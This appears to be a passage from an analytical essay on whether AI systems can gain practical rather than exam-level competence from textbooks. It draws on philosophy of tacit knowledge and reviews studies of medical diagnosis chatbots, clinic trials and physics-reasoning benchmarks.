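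Polanyi's earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) has an example closer to the cardiologist's work. A medical student attends a course on diagnosing lung disease from X-rays. At first he can see only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and the experts seem to be making things up. After some weeks of looking at X-rays while they talk, he begins to see the lungs, and later the signs of disease in them. The student could get the experts' vocabulary from a book, but he learns what the words refer to by looking at many cases with someone who already knows.

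The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this kind of observation to criticize artificial intelligence. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described five stages of acquiring a skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver changes gear at a speed the instructor specified. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. An expert has met so many situations that he usually sees at once what to do, and he falls back on rules mainly when something goes wrong.

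The brothers supported this with an experiment. They had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he wasn't working through rules in words, but the experiment tested only one player, and unconscious calculation could produce the same result.

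Dreyfus concluded that expert systems would not match experts. He argued that when engineers ask experts for their rules, the experts recall the ones they used as learners, so the program stays at a learner's level. Feigenbaum judged some expert systems to be world-class, which counts against Dreyfus's conclusion as a general law, at least for well-defined problems. But Dreyfus's account of learning still poses a problem for the textbook-reading argument, because if a textbook mainly supplies a novice's rules, a system that had absorbed it perfectly would still be a novice, though a well-informed one.

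### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson used an argument from grammar to challenge Ryle in *Knowing How* (2001). If Mary knows where her piano is, she knows a fact that answers the question of where it is. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form, so they argue that it should also mean she knows a fact. In their account, knowing how to swim is knowing that a particular way of swimming is a way for you to swim.

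They also thought the regress could be stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains that one common version of the regress assumes people must contemplate a fact whenever they use it. But someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door without contemplating the fact that this opens it. If people can use a fact automatically, they don't need a prior act of thought to use it, so the regress doesn't start.

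*Problems with Intellectualism* objects that the automatic mechanisms Stanley relies on to stop the regress can't adequately explain skilled action. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot does something intelligent even if she doesn't do it on purpose, so we can ask again what makes her use of the fact intelligent. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, credits Stanley and Williamson with starting the current debate and calls their proposal highly contested.

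A swimming lesson provides the obvious counterexample to the view that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. An instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully says that this is a way you could swim too. You believe her, so you know the relevant fact, but you still don't know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that you must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which is roughly how someone who can use the fact knows it. Critics find this obscure, or suspect that it is knowing how under another name.

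The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea of practical grasp more exact by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into operations the machine can already perform. Similarly, in her view, grasping a task practically means representing it as a combination of steps one can already carry out.

If Stanley and Williamson are right that skill consists of knowing facts, one can't argue that a machine lacks skill simply because it knows only facts. But the machine would still have to grasp those facts practically, and reading a true sentence about swimming doesn't guarantee that. On Pavese's version, how much a book can teach depends on what its reader can already do. A recipe is enough for someone who can already chop, fry and taste. A system that can already question people, calculate doses and write orders might learn a good deal of cardiology from a book,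 because it would mostly be learning how to combine those steps. It would not learn to thread a catheter unless it could already make something like the necessary movements.

The dispute matters less to the textbook-reading argument than one might expect, because both sides agree that people can hear or read the facts about a task and still be unable to do it.

### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

A wager from 2002 concerns almost the same issue. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet $20,000 on Kapor's prediction that "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test" (Kapor and Kurzweil, *Bet 1*, 2002). The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) describes the wager as the first long-term bet for the Long Now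 Foundation, which administers it.

Kurzweil expected machines to gain much of their knowledge by reading scanned books and other printed matter. He also expected researchers to learn how the human brain works and build programs on the same principles. Kapor disputed the claim about reading, arguing that people learn mainly from experience and that what they get from books depends on it. Most of what they know about bodies, perceptions and feelings, he said, is tacit and nobody has written it down. He thought a machine that had scanned a whole library would have a lopsided mind, and a judge would recognise it by what it didn't know.

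The test is much more demanding than a short chat. Under the rules in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges each interview the computer and three humans by text message for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. In 2014, some people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil stood to gain from agreeing, but found the program lacking and posted a transcript. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

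The bet is not due until 2029. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on this particular test, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), which is due to be settled on 1 January 2030. Its 524 forecasters have put the chance of a pass at 85%, so most of them evidently expect Kapor to lose.

Kapor could lose the bet even if he is right about how people learn. Someone who has burned a hand on a stove can't fully convey the feeling, but millions of people have written about burns, and a model can learn from them what a burned person is likely to say. That is enough to pass the test, because the judges receive only text. For the same reason, a win for Kurzweil would not show that a machine can practise cardiology. A convincing two-hour conversation about being a doctor doesn't involve examining a patient or finding out three weeks later that a drug was the wrong one.

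### Denning's version of the objection

In his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*, the computer scientist Peter Denning renews Kapor's objection with language models in mind. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five areas of tacit knowledge that he believes machine learning can't capture: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. He points out that a great violinist can't tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music.

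Denning's main argument concerns what he calls the representation problem. A computer can work only on data and instructions that someone has encoded in a physical form it can process. Tacit knowledge is hard to encode because we don't know how we hold it, so he concludes that computers can't acquire it. As evidence he cites Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database of facts. After forty years it had 25 million entries but still didn't give expert systems the background they needed.

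Cyc is good evidence that people can't state all of their common sense, as Ryle and Polanyi would have predicted. But it is poor evidence about systems that learn from examples, because they can acquire a skill that nobody has stated. For example, most native English speakers can't explain the rules for ordering adjectives, but their tacit knowledge leaves patterns in what they write, and language models have learned to follow the rules from those patterns.

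Denning partly concedes this, since he expects neural networks to develop their own tacit knowledge, which humans will be unable to read. If so, a machine can hold knowledge that nobody encoded, and the representation problem is no longer a general barrier. He can still argue that a machine's tacit knowledge will differ from a person's, and that a robot violinist wouldn't know how the music feels. Those differences matter a great deal for some questions about machines, but the supposition requires only competent work.

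### Learning from records and by trial

Some of a profession's tacit knowledge plainly leaves a pattern in data. Case reports describe how doctors reached a diagnosis, including their wrong turns. Transcripts of consultations show how an experienced doctor gets a reluctant patient to mention the tablets he takes for his back. Recordings of operations show what the surgeon's hands did, even when the surgeon couldn't have described it. Programs already learn to read chest X-rays from large sets of labelled images, which is fairly close to how Polanyi's student learned.

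Records also leave things out. Doctors tend to write up unusual cases, and their notes omit whatever seemed too obvious to mention. A transcript doesn't show how firmly a doctor pressed on a swollen ankle. And a system that needed records of ten thousand consultations to learn cardiology might be very capable, but it wouldn't have learned the field from a textbook. A new field would have no such records to learn from.

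Machines can also learn by trial and error, as AlphaStar did by playing against itself, without anyone having to put the skill into words. But AlphaStar could lose any number of games, and each result was available as soon as the game ended. A clinic offers few attempts and slow results, and mistakes can harm patients. Simulated patients would help only as far as the simulation was accurate, and its designers would have to build in the details that books leave out.

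Human doctors also need supervised practice. In the United States, a cardiologist usually treats patients under supervision for six years after medical school, three as a resident in internal medicine and three as a cardiology fellow. If the objection from tacit knowledge shows only that machines would need this practice too, it leaves open whether they can match people.

If we suppose the machine can also do a residency, it could learn some of what books omit the way young doctors do, by making decisions and being corrected by someone experienced. The objection is much weaker against this version, although manual skills would still require a suitable body. But the machine would also have to retain and use what its supervisors taught it over several years, which requires continual learning or a good substitute.

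### A trial with laboratory novices

There is limited experimental evidence on how far written guidance takes a beginner in hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They attempted five biology tasks without an instructor, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group could use the internet but no language models, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Both could try each task as often as they liked.

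The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. In cell culture, one of the three tasks, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

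The preference for YouTube fits Polanyi's view that people learn some things better by watching than by reading. The cell-culture result is evidence against that view. The researchers had expected that task to be hard because beginners normally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without one.

The trial is weak evidence about textbooks because both groups had plenty of written guidance, as well as videos and weeks of practice. Neither group had an experienced instructor, so the trial can't show how much supervision would have added. So few people finished the core tasks that it could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. It tested people using mid-2025 models, so it doesn't measure what a machine could learn from the same material.

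## The physician: from examination to practice

A 58-year-old woman comes to a clinic because her chest has hurt since breakfast. The cause may be a strained muscle, acid rising from her stomach, a blocked coronary artery, or a tear in the aorta, the large artery that carries blood out of the heart. Drugs that stop blood from clotting are standard treatment for a blocked coronary artery but can kill someone with a torn aorta, so the doctor can't treat the most likely cause and see what happens. The table lists the steps in her case and how much of each step a written examination measures.

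| Step | What the doctor does | What a written examination measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History | Asks when the pain began, what it feels like, where it spreads and which drugs she takes, and notices what she leaves out | Almost nothing, because the question states the history |
| Examination | Watches her breathing, listens to her heart, compares the blood pressure in her two arms | How to interpret findings that someone else obtained |
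| Tests | Orders an electrocardiogram at once and repeated blood tests for heart damage, and decides whether she needs a scan | Choosing the next test, usually from a short list |
| Diagnosis | Weighs the possible causes and decides when the evidence is good enough | Most of the step, once the facts are on the page |
| Treatment | Picks a drug and dose that suit her kidneys and her other tablets, and persuades her to stay | Choosing the drug or procedure |
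| Follow-up | Finds out whether she took the tablets and whether the diagnosis was right, and changes the plan if not | Almost nothing, because the question ends with the answer |

Someone with exam competence can handle most of the middle rows. Practical competence requires all six, and a mistake in an early step spoils the later ones. If the doctor never learns that the patient's pain started suddenly and spread to her back, he may not think of the aorta at all.

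### Licensing examinations

Researchers used to judge medical AI mainly by multiple-choice questions like those on US medical licensing exams. The pass mark on MedQA, a popular collection of such questions, is about 60%. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes current scores on licensing exams as nearly perfect. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) calls the multiple-choice tests saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

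The scores show competence at exams in a field that pre-training had covered thoroughly. Nori and colleagues add that a one-turn quiz can hide bad habits, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, sticking to a first impression and ordering tests indiscriminately. A candidate who would have ordered every available scan for the woman gets the same mark as one who would have asked two good questions.

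Each examination question also has a single wording, while patients describe the same illness in many ways. In a study by Bean and colleagues, two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, and got opposite advice. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A single pair can't show how often a change of wording changes the advice, but a test with only one wording per question would miss the problem.

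### Diagnosis when the system has to ask

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built a benchmark from 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. The system being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the system orders a test that the real doctors never did, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because a missing result would reveal that the system is on the wrong track. Each test adds its price to a running bill.

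OpenAI's o3 model, given only a short instruction, diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly and spent an average of $7,850 per patient. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses and another who argues against the leading one. Using o3, MAI-DxO reached 79.9% for about $2,400 per patient, or 85.5% in a more expensive setting. Twenty-one American and British physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 19.9% at a cost of $2,963, and the best of them scored 41%.

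The gap is very large, but the comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. They were all generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist, and they were not allowed to look anything up. The test also included no healthy people or people with trivial complaints, so it did not measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a serious disease in someone who had only strained a muscle. Telling the two apart is a large part of a doctor's work with chest pain.

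The models probably didn't get this result by remembering the published cases. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases until they had finished designing the system, and most of these were published after the models' training data ended. The systems did at least as well on these cases as on the older ones.

One patient in the test had drunk hand sanitiser in hospital. On its own, o3 fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel version asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything and solved the case for $795. The model had the same medical knowledge both times, so it failed because of how it used that knowledge, which was also the most common problem on CL-bench. Physicians helped to design the panel, so part of its good strategy came from human advice rather than reading. However,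 o3 was nearly as accurate without the panel, and the advice mainly saved money.

This is a clear step beyond exam competence, because the system has to gather the facts. It still falls well short of practice. The Gatekeeper answers in clinical language, unlike a real patient, who may be frightened or forget to mention a tablet, and the case ends at the diagnosis.

Models look weaker when they have to interview someone who behaves more like a patient. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored on average 27 percentage points higher than the strongest model built for medicine, and the experts 37 points higher. Raters also gave the experts better marks for interviewing, but preferred the best models' treatment recommendations. The human participants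 worked in the same simulated hospital, so the models' lower scores are due to the models and not the simulation.

### AMIE with real patients

Google has gone further by testing a diagnostic chatbot with real patients. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) runs on Google's general Gemini models without extra medical training, though clinicians helped refine its instructions. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 adults by text at a Boston primary care clinic in 2025, up to five days before their urgent care appointments. A physician watched each conversation and could stop it. No physician had to, but one corrected AMIE when it described a patient's past operation as upcoming.

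Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities had included that diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases and ranked it first in 55. Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and better value for money.

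AMIE's performance is hard to separate from the clinicians' for two reasons. The clinicians received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment, and most of those who answered the survey had been able to read them, so their own diagnoses were not independent. And in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the reviewers often had to rely on the judgment of a clinician who might have read AMIE's list. Some of AMIE's shortfall, however, reflects missing information, because it had only a text conversation to go on, while the clinicians could ask further questions and, at in-person visits, examine the patient.

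The study is good evidence that a general model can take a medical history from real people, which is part of practical competence. But it excluded people who needed emergency care, had a mental health complaint or were known to be pregnant. The woman with chest pain could have taken part only if the clinic's staff had already decided she wasn't in immediate danger, which is the most urgent judgment in her case.

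Several studies have now found this weakness on cost. In Microsoft's test, o3 on its own spent more than twice as much as the physicians. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a comparison across 200 cases, in which the tests and referrals recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. Examinations would not have revealed this, because they don't measure the cost of unnecessary scans. These scans matter to patients as well as insurers, because they can turn up a harmless abnormality that leads to a risky procedure. MAI-DxO's lower costs suggest that better instructions can fix much of the problem.

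### Physicians and a model reading the same records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the AMIE study, is a broader comparison of OpenAI's o1 models with physicians. Five of its six experiments used written cases. On five cases about managing treatment, for example, o1-preview earned a median of 89% of the available points, compared with 34% for physicians using ordinary reference sources. The physicians' answers came from an earlier trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, which randomly gave some of its 92 physicians access to GPT-4, an older model. Those with access scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%.

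In one written case, the task was to estimate the probability of cardiac ischaemia, in which too little blood reaches the heart muscle, before and after a test result. After the result, o1-preview's estimates were substantially more accurate than those of GPT-4 or the human clinicians, who came from a national sample of 553. A doctor seeing the woman with chest pain has to make this kind of estimate when her blood test comes back. But in the experiment, the case stated the patient's symptoms and someone else had chosen the test.

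The sixth experiment used the records of 76 real patients from an emergency department in Boston. The o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses based on what each record contained at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from the model. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

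| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

The experiment used the hospital's messy, unedited records, so it is more realistic than an exam question. The model's lead was largest when the least information was available. That makes sense if its main advantage is recalling more of the diseases that could cause a given complaint, which matters less once test results have ruled most of them out.

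But nurses and doctors had decided what to ask, measure and write down, so the result shows competence at a demanding kind of exam, one that uses real facts instead of invented ones. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, rather than the exact diagnosis. In one of the written experiments, o1-preview did not list significantly more of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss than physicians or GPT-4 did. For a patient with chest pain, failing to consider a torn aorta is much worse than confusing two harmless causes.

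The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, and the journal version dropped "Superhuman". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that the model had produced second opinions and had not managed patients in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that the study didn't analyse which patients the model got wrong. Even with a good average, its errors could be concentrated among, say, older people with unusual symptoms.

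### When patients have to explain themselves

Bean and colleagues tested how well a model's medical knowledge reaches the person who needs it. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in a scenario, name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home.

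Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

The transcripts show that information was lost at several points. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out important facts, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Across the whole experiment, the models named a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations. People then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers. Choosing was hard because only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were correct.

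If the standard is exam competence, it's fair to say that the models were competent and the users were not. But a practising doctor is also supposed to get the facts out of a patient who doesn't know which ones matter, and to make the advice clear enough to follow. By that standard, much of what looks like the users' failure is the models' failure too. Even when given the whole scenario with no user involved, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time.

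Bean and colleagues tested models that are now old and had no special instructions for conducting an interview. AMIE, which is instructed to ask follow-up questions and check its understanding with the patient, suggests that a better-designed system would lose less information. Users with medical training also seem to lose less. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. This trial and Bean's used different cases, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

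Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. When a language model played the part of the human participants, these simulated users did better than the real people, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. This is a reason to be cautious about any test with simulated patients, including Microsoft's.

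### Trials in working clinics

The strongest evidence from ordinary care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the company first tried decision trees that reminded clinicians what to do about common conditions, but these didn't work well for the variety of problems patients brought in. Penda then moved to a language model that reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. This modestly supports the breadth premise, since hand-written rules proved too narrow even within a single field.

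In a randomised trial of the tool, AI Consult, GPT-4o checked the notes of half of the clinicians at 16 clinics. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the results from nearly 10,000 visits. Six Kenyan family physicians judged that the clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. Treatment failures, such as deaths or symptoms that didn't go away, were 23% less common with the tool, but too few occurred for the difference to be statistically significant. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the study, estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

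The article describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician thought he had a cold until a yellow box appeared with advice to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The model had flagged the high pulse in the notes, and the clinician did everything that required ears, hands or a conversation with the family. The trial therefore shows that a clinician and a model together can do better work than a clinician alone, but it doesn't measure what the model could do by itself.

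Ada Health (2026) announced a study of its own commercial symptom checker, used by 1,470 adults in Portugal who were deciding where to seek care. It reported that the share choosing an appropriate level of care rose from 29.8% before the assessment to 64.4% afterwards. The announcement mentions no control group, and some people would have changed their plans anyway as their symptoms got better or worse.

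### Acting without a doctor's approval

American law generally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so even a competent machine would normally need a human's signature. Utah, which can waive laws for companies with promising technology, has made an exception for a chatbot called Doctronic, allowing it to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the chatbot can renew 190 common drugs, but not painkillers, ADHD drugs or injections. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the chatbot may renew that class by itself. It passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

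The move to full autonomy took longer than the headlines in January suggested. In July, AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order, although the company expected to stop this soon. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked Utah to halt the programme. Alan Smith, the board's head, told AP that after six months he often finds a patient's condition has changed, and that blood thinners, which are on the list, become dangerous if someone has developed a stomach ulcer. The state had meanwhile removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. The head of Utah's AI office thought Doctronic had so far been too cautious and had sent doctors many uncontroversial cases.

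By October, four companies had pilots in Utah, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

Renewing a prescription is work with real consequences, so doing it well is practical competence, but only in a very small part of medicine. There is little published evidence of competence even in that part. Doctronic told regulators that its treatment plans matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, and a paper by its own scientists found that its diagnoses matched doctors' in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations. Neither figure measures whether it renews the right prescriptions. A narrow system with good rules could probably do much of this job. Regulators first let machines act where the task is routine and the risk looks manageable, so permission to act is poor evidence of general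 ability.

### What a fair test would require

None of these studies tests the supposition, because every model's pre-training had already covered medicine. A fair test needs a specialty that is new to the system, and there are three ways to get one, all with drawbacks.

Developers could train a model on data that excludes cardiology. This would be expensive, and they would have to remove it from patients' forums, novels and physiology textbooks as well as medical journals. They could instead wait for a disease or treatment that appears after training ends, which would provide real patients but cover only a small piece of a specialty. Or physicians could invent a specialty, with its own organ, diseases and drugs, and write a textbook for it. CL-bench did something similar with the law of a fictional country. An invented specialty would certainly be new to the model, but actors would have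 to play its patients.

The same system should see patients both with and without the book. Doctors from other specialties, such as dermatologists, should study the same book for a reasonable time and see the same kinds of patients. Unlike the clinicians in the AMIE study, they should not see the system's suggestions. The comparison would be fair to a system that had kept the rest of medicine in its training, because these doctors would know it too. Testing whether a machine can learn to be a doctor from nothing would mean removing all of medicine from its training, which is far harder.

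Patients in the test should reveal some facts only if asked, and some patients should have nothing seriously wrong with them. A nurse could carry out any physical examination the system requested and report the findings, so that the lack of hands wouldn't count against it. Diagnostic tests should cost money and take time. The patients should come back after a few weeks, some of them no better, and the system should have to notice this and change the plan.

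With real patients, a doctor would have to make the final decisions. The system could record its own decision before the doctor acted, but when the two disagreed, nobody would learn how the patient would have fared under the system's choice. Trials would also have to be large to detect rare harms, as the Kenyan trial showed, although they could be smaller among high-risk patients, such as people who come to emergency departments with chest pain. Actors with invented diseases avoid both problems, because the designers can decide in advance what each treatment does.

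The system and the dermatologists should also take a second version of the test after the same amount of supervised practice. A system that succeeded only in the second version would have learned cardiology roughly as people do. It would then have to learn another specialty without its engineers changing it, because its success in cardiology could come from a method that happens to suit that field.

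## The physicist: from solving problems to doing physics

A space agency wants to know where a probe will be in thirty days if it coasts around the sun. A textbook would set this as a problem and state the sun's mass and the probe's position and velocity. On a real mission, a physicist must first decide which influences to include in her model. She can probably ignore distant asteroids, but perhaps not the slight pressure of sunlight on the solar panels. If the probe still drifts off course, she may need a new result, such as a formula for the push from the probe's own escaping heat. Someone must then design and run an experiment to test the formula.

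Physics examinations consist mostly of set problems. Practical competence requires more than solving these, but it does not always require all four kinds of work, since a good theorist may never run an experiment.

### Two ways to predict an orbit

The physicist can answer a question about the probe correctly by using the law that governs its motion. According to Newton, the sun pulls on the probe with a force F = GMm/r², where M and m are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The physicist calculates the pull at the probe's present position, uses it to update the probe's velocity, works out where the probe will be a short time later, and repeats the calculation from there.

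The same answer can come from a pattern. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses before anyone knew why. A physicist could fit an ellipse to the probe's past positions and follow the curve forward without calculating any force.

Both methods work while the engine is off. If the engine fires for ten minutes, the Newtonian method needs one extra term for the engine's push. The old ellipse is wrong after that, and it can't be used to work out the correction. If an exam covered only coasting probes, an examiner could not tell from the answers which method a student had used.

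### A model trained on planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote the positions out as sequences of coordinates. They chose to leave out the planets' pull on one another because it is tiny. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict each next position. The training data contained 20 billion tokens and no text.

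The model predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planets didn't move.

To find out what the model based its predictions on, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on new tasks and examined how it generalized from a few examples. Newton's laws determine a planet's motion from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a simple function of that state. A model that relied on the state would have given similar outputs for similar states. This model often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

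The researchers also trained the model to predict the force directly. Given the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version with 10,000 simulated solar systems, the researchers applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions of the force's strength. They repeated the search on five random samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three did not include distance. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. When they applied the same search to the predictions of a simple comparison method that was given the true states, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

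Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned different rules of thumb for different parts of the data. The odd formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a search for short formulas will return a strange one whenever the predictions are poor. But the formulas leave little doubt that the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Models trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. When the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The model had often recovered only as much of the position as it needed for its original training task.

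### What the orbit experiment implies for language models

Some of the failure came from how the researchers had set up the model. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication of which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned the layout of space too roughly to calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not send a predicted planet into the sun.

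They then varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100, its internal values encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less accurately. With only two, the reverse was true. The ellipse-fitting version made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured fitting an ellipse over learning the force law.

Two positions are enough to work out a velocity, and applying Newton's law requires no earlier positions. Liu and colleagues chose the two-position limit because they already knew the law, but a physicist facing an unknown force would not have that hint. They also used simpler orbits than Vafa's team. Finding the force encoded inside a model also does not prove that the model uses it.

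None of these small models was trained on text. Newton's law appears many times in a frontier language model's pre-training data, and the model can state the law and write a program that applies it, so the orbit experiment can't show that such a model lacks the law. The experiment also tests whether a model can discover a law from data, whereas a textbook states the law. But the experiment does show that near-perfect answers to one kind of question are poor evidence about how a system produced them, and that applies to a language model's exam scores too.

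Vafa and colleagues ran one test on language models themselves, using o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave a model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them, without saying what those numbers were, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although a physicist with a calculator could have noticed that multiplying each number by the squared distance from the sun gives the same result. Models of that period could recite the inverse-square law, so they apparently failed to recognise a case of it, much like Feynman's students in Brazil. However, five solar systems are a small sample, and the models date from mid-2025.

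### Research problems with known answers

Physicists have written harder tests for language models, with problems closer to research. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) ranges from advanced undergraduate exercises to research-level problems. Zhu, Tian and colleagues introduced CritPt in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025). All 71 of its challenges are research-level, and more than 50 physicists wrote them from their own work, in fields from string theory to biophysics. They compare the difficulty to that of a warm-up project for a junior graduate student.

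Every problem is unpublished, to avoid contamination. Some change a published result, some apply a known method to a new system, and others ask for a difficult step that a paper skipped. The answers, such as long decimals, algebraic expressions or short programs, are hard to guess, and a computer can mark them. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, expert review took more than 40 hours per challenge.

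| Date | Model | Extra software | CritPt score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | None | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | Code and web search | 12.6% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | None | 9.1% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | None | 30.6% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | physics-intern | 31.4% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | None | 35.7% |

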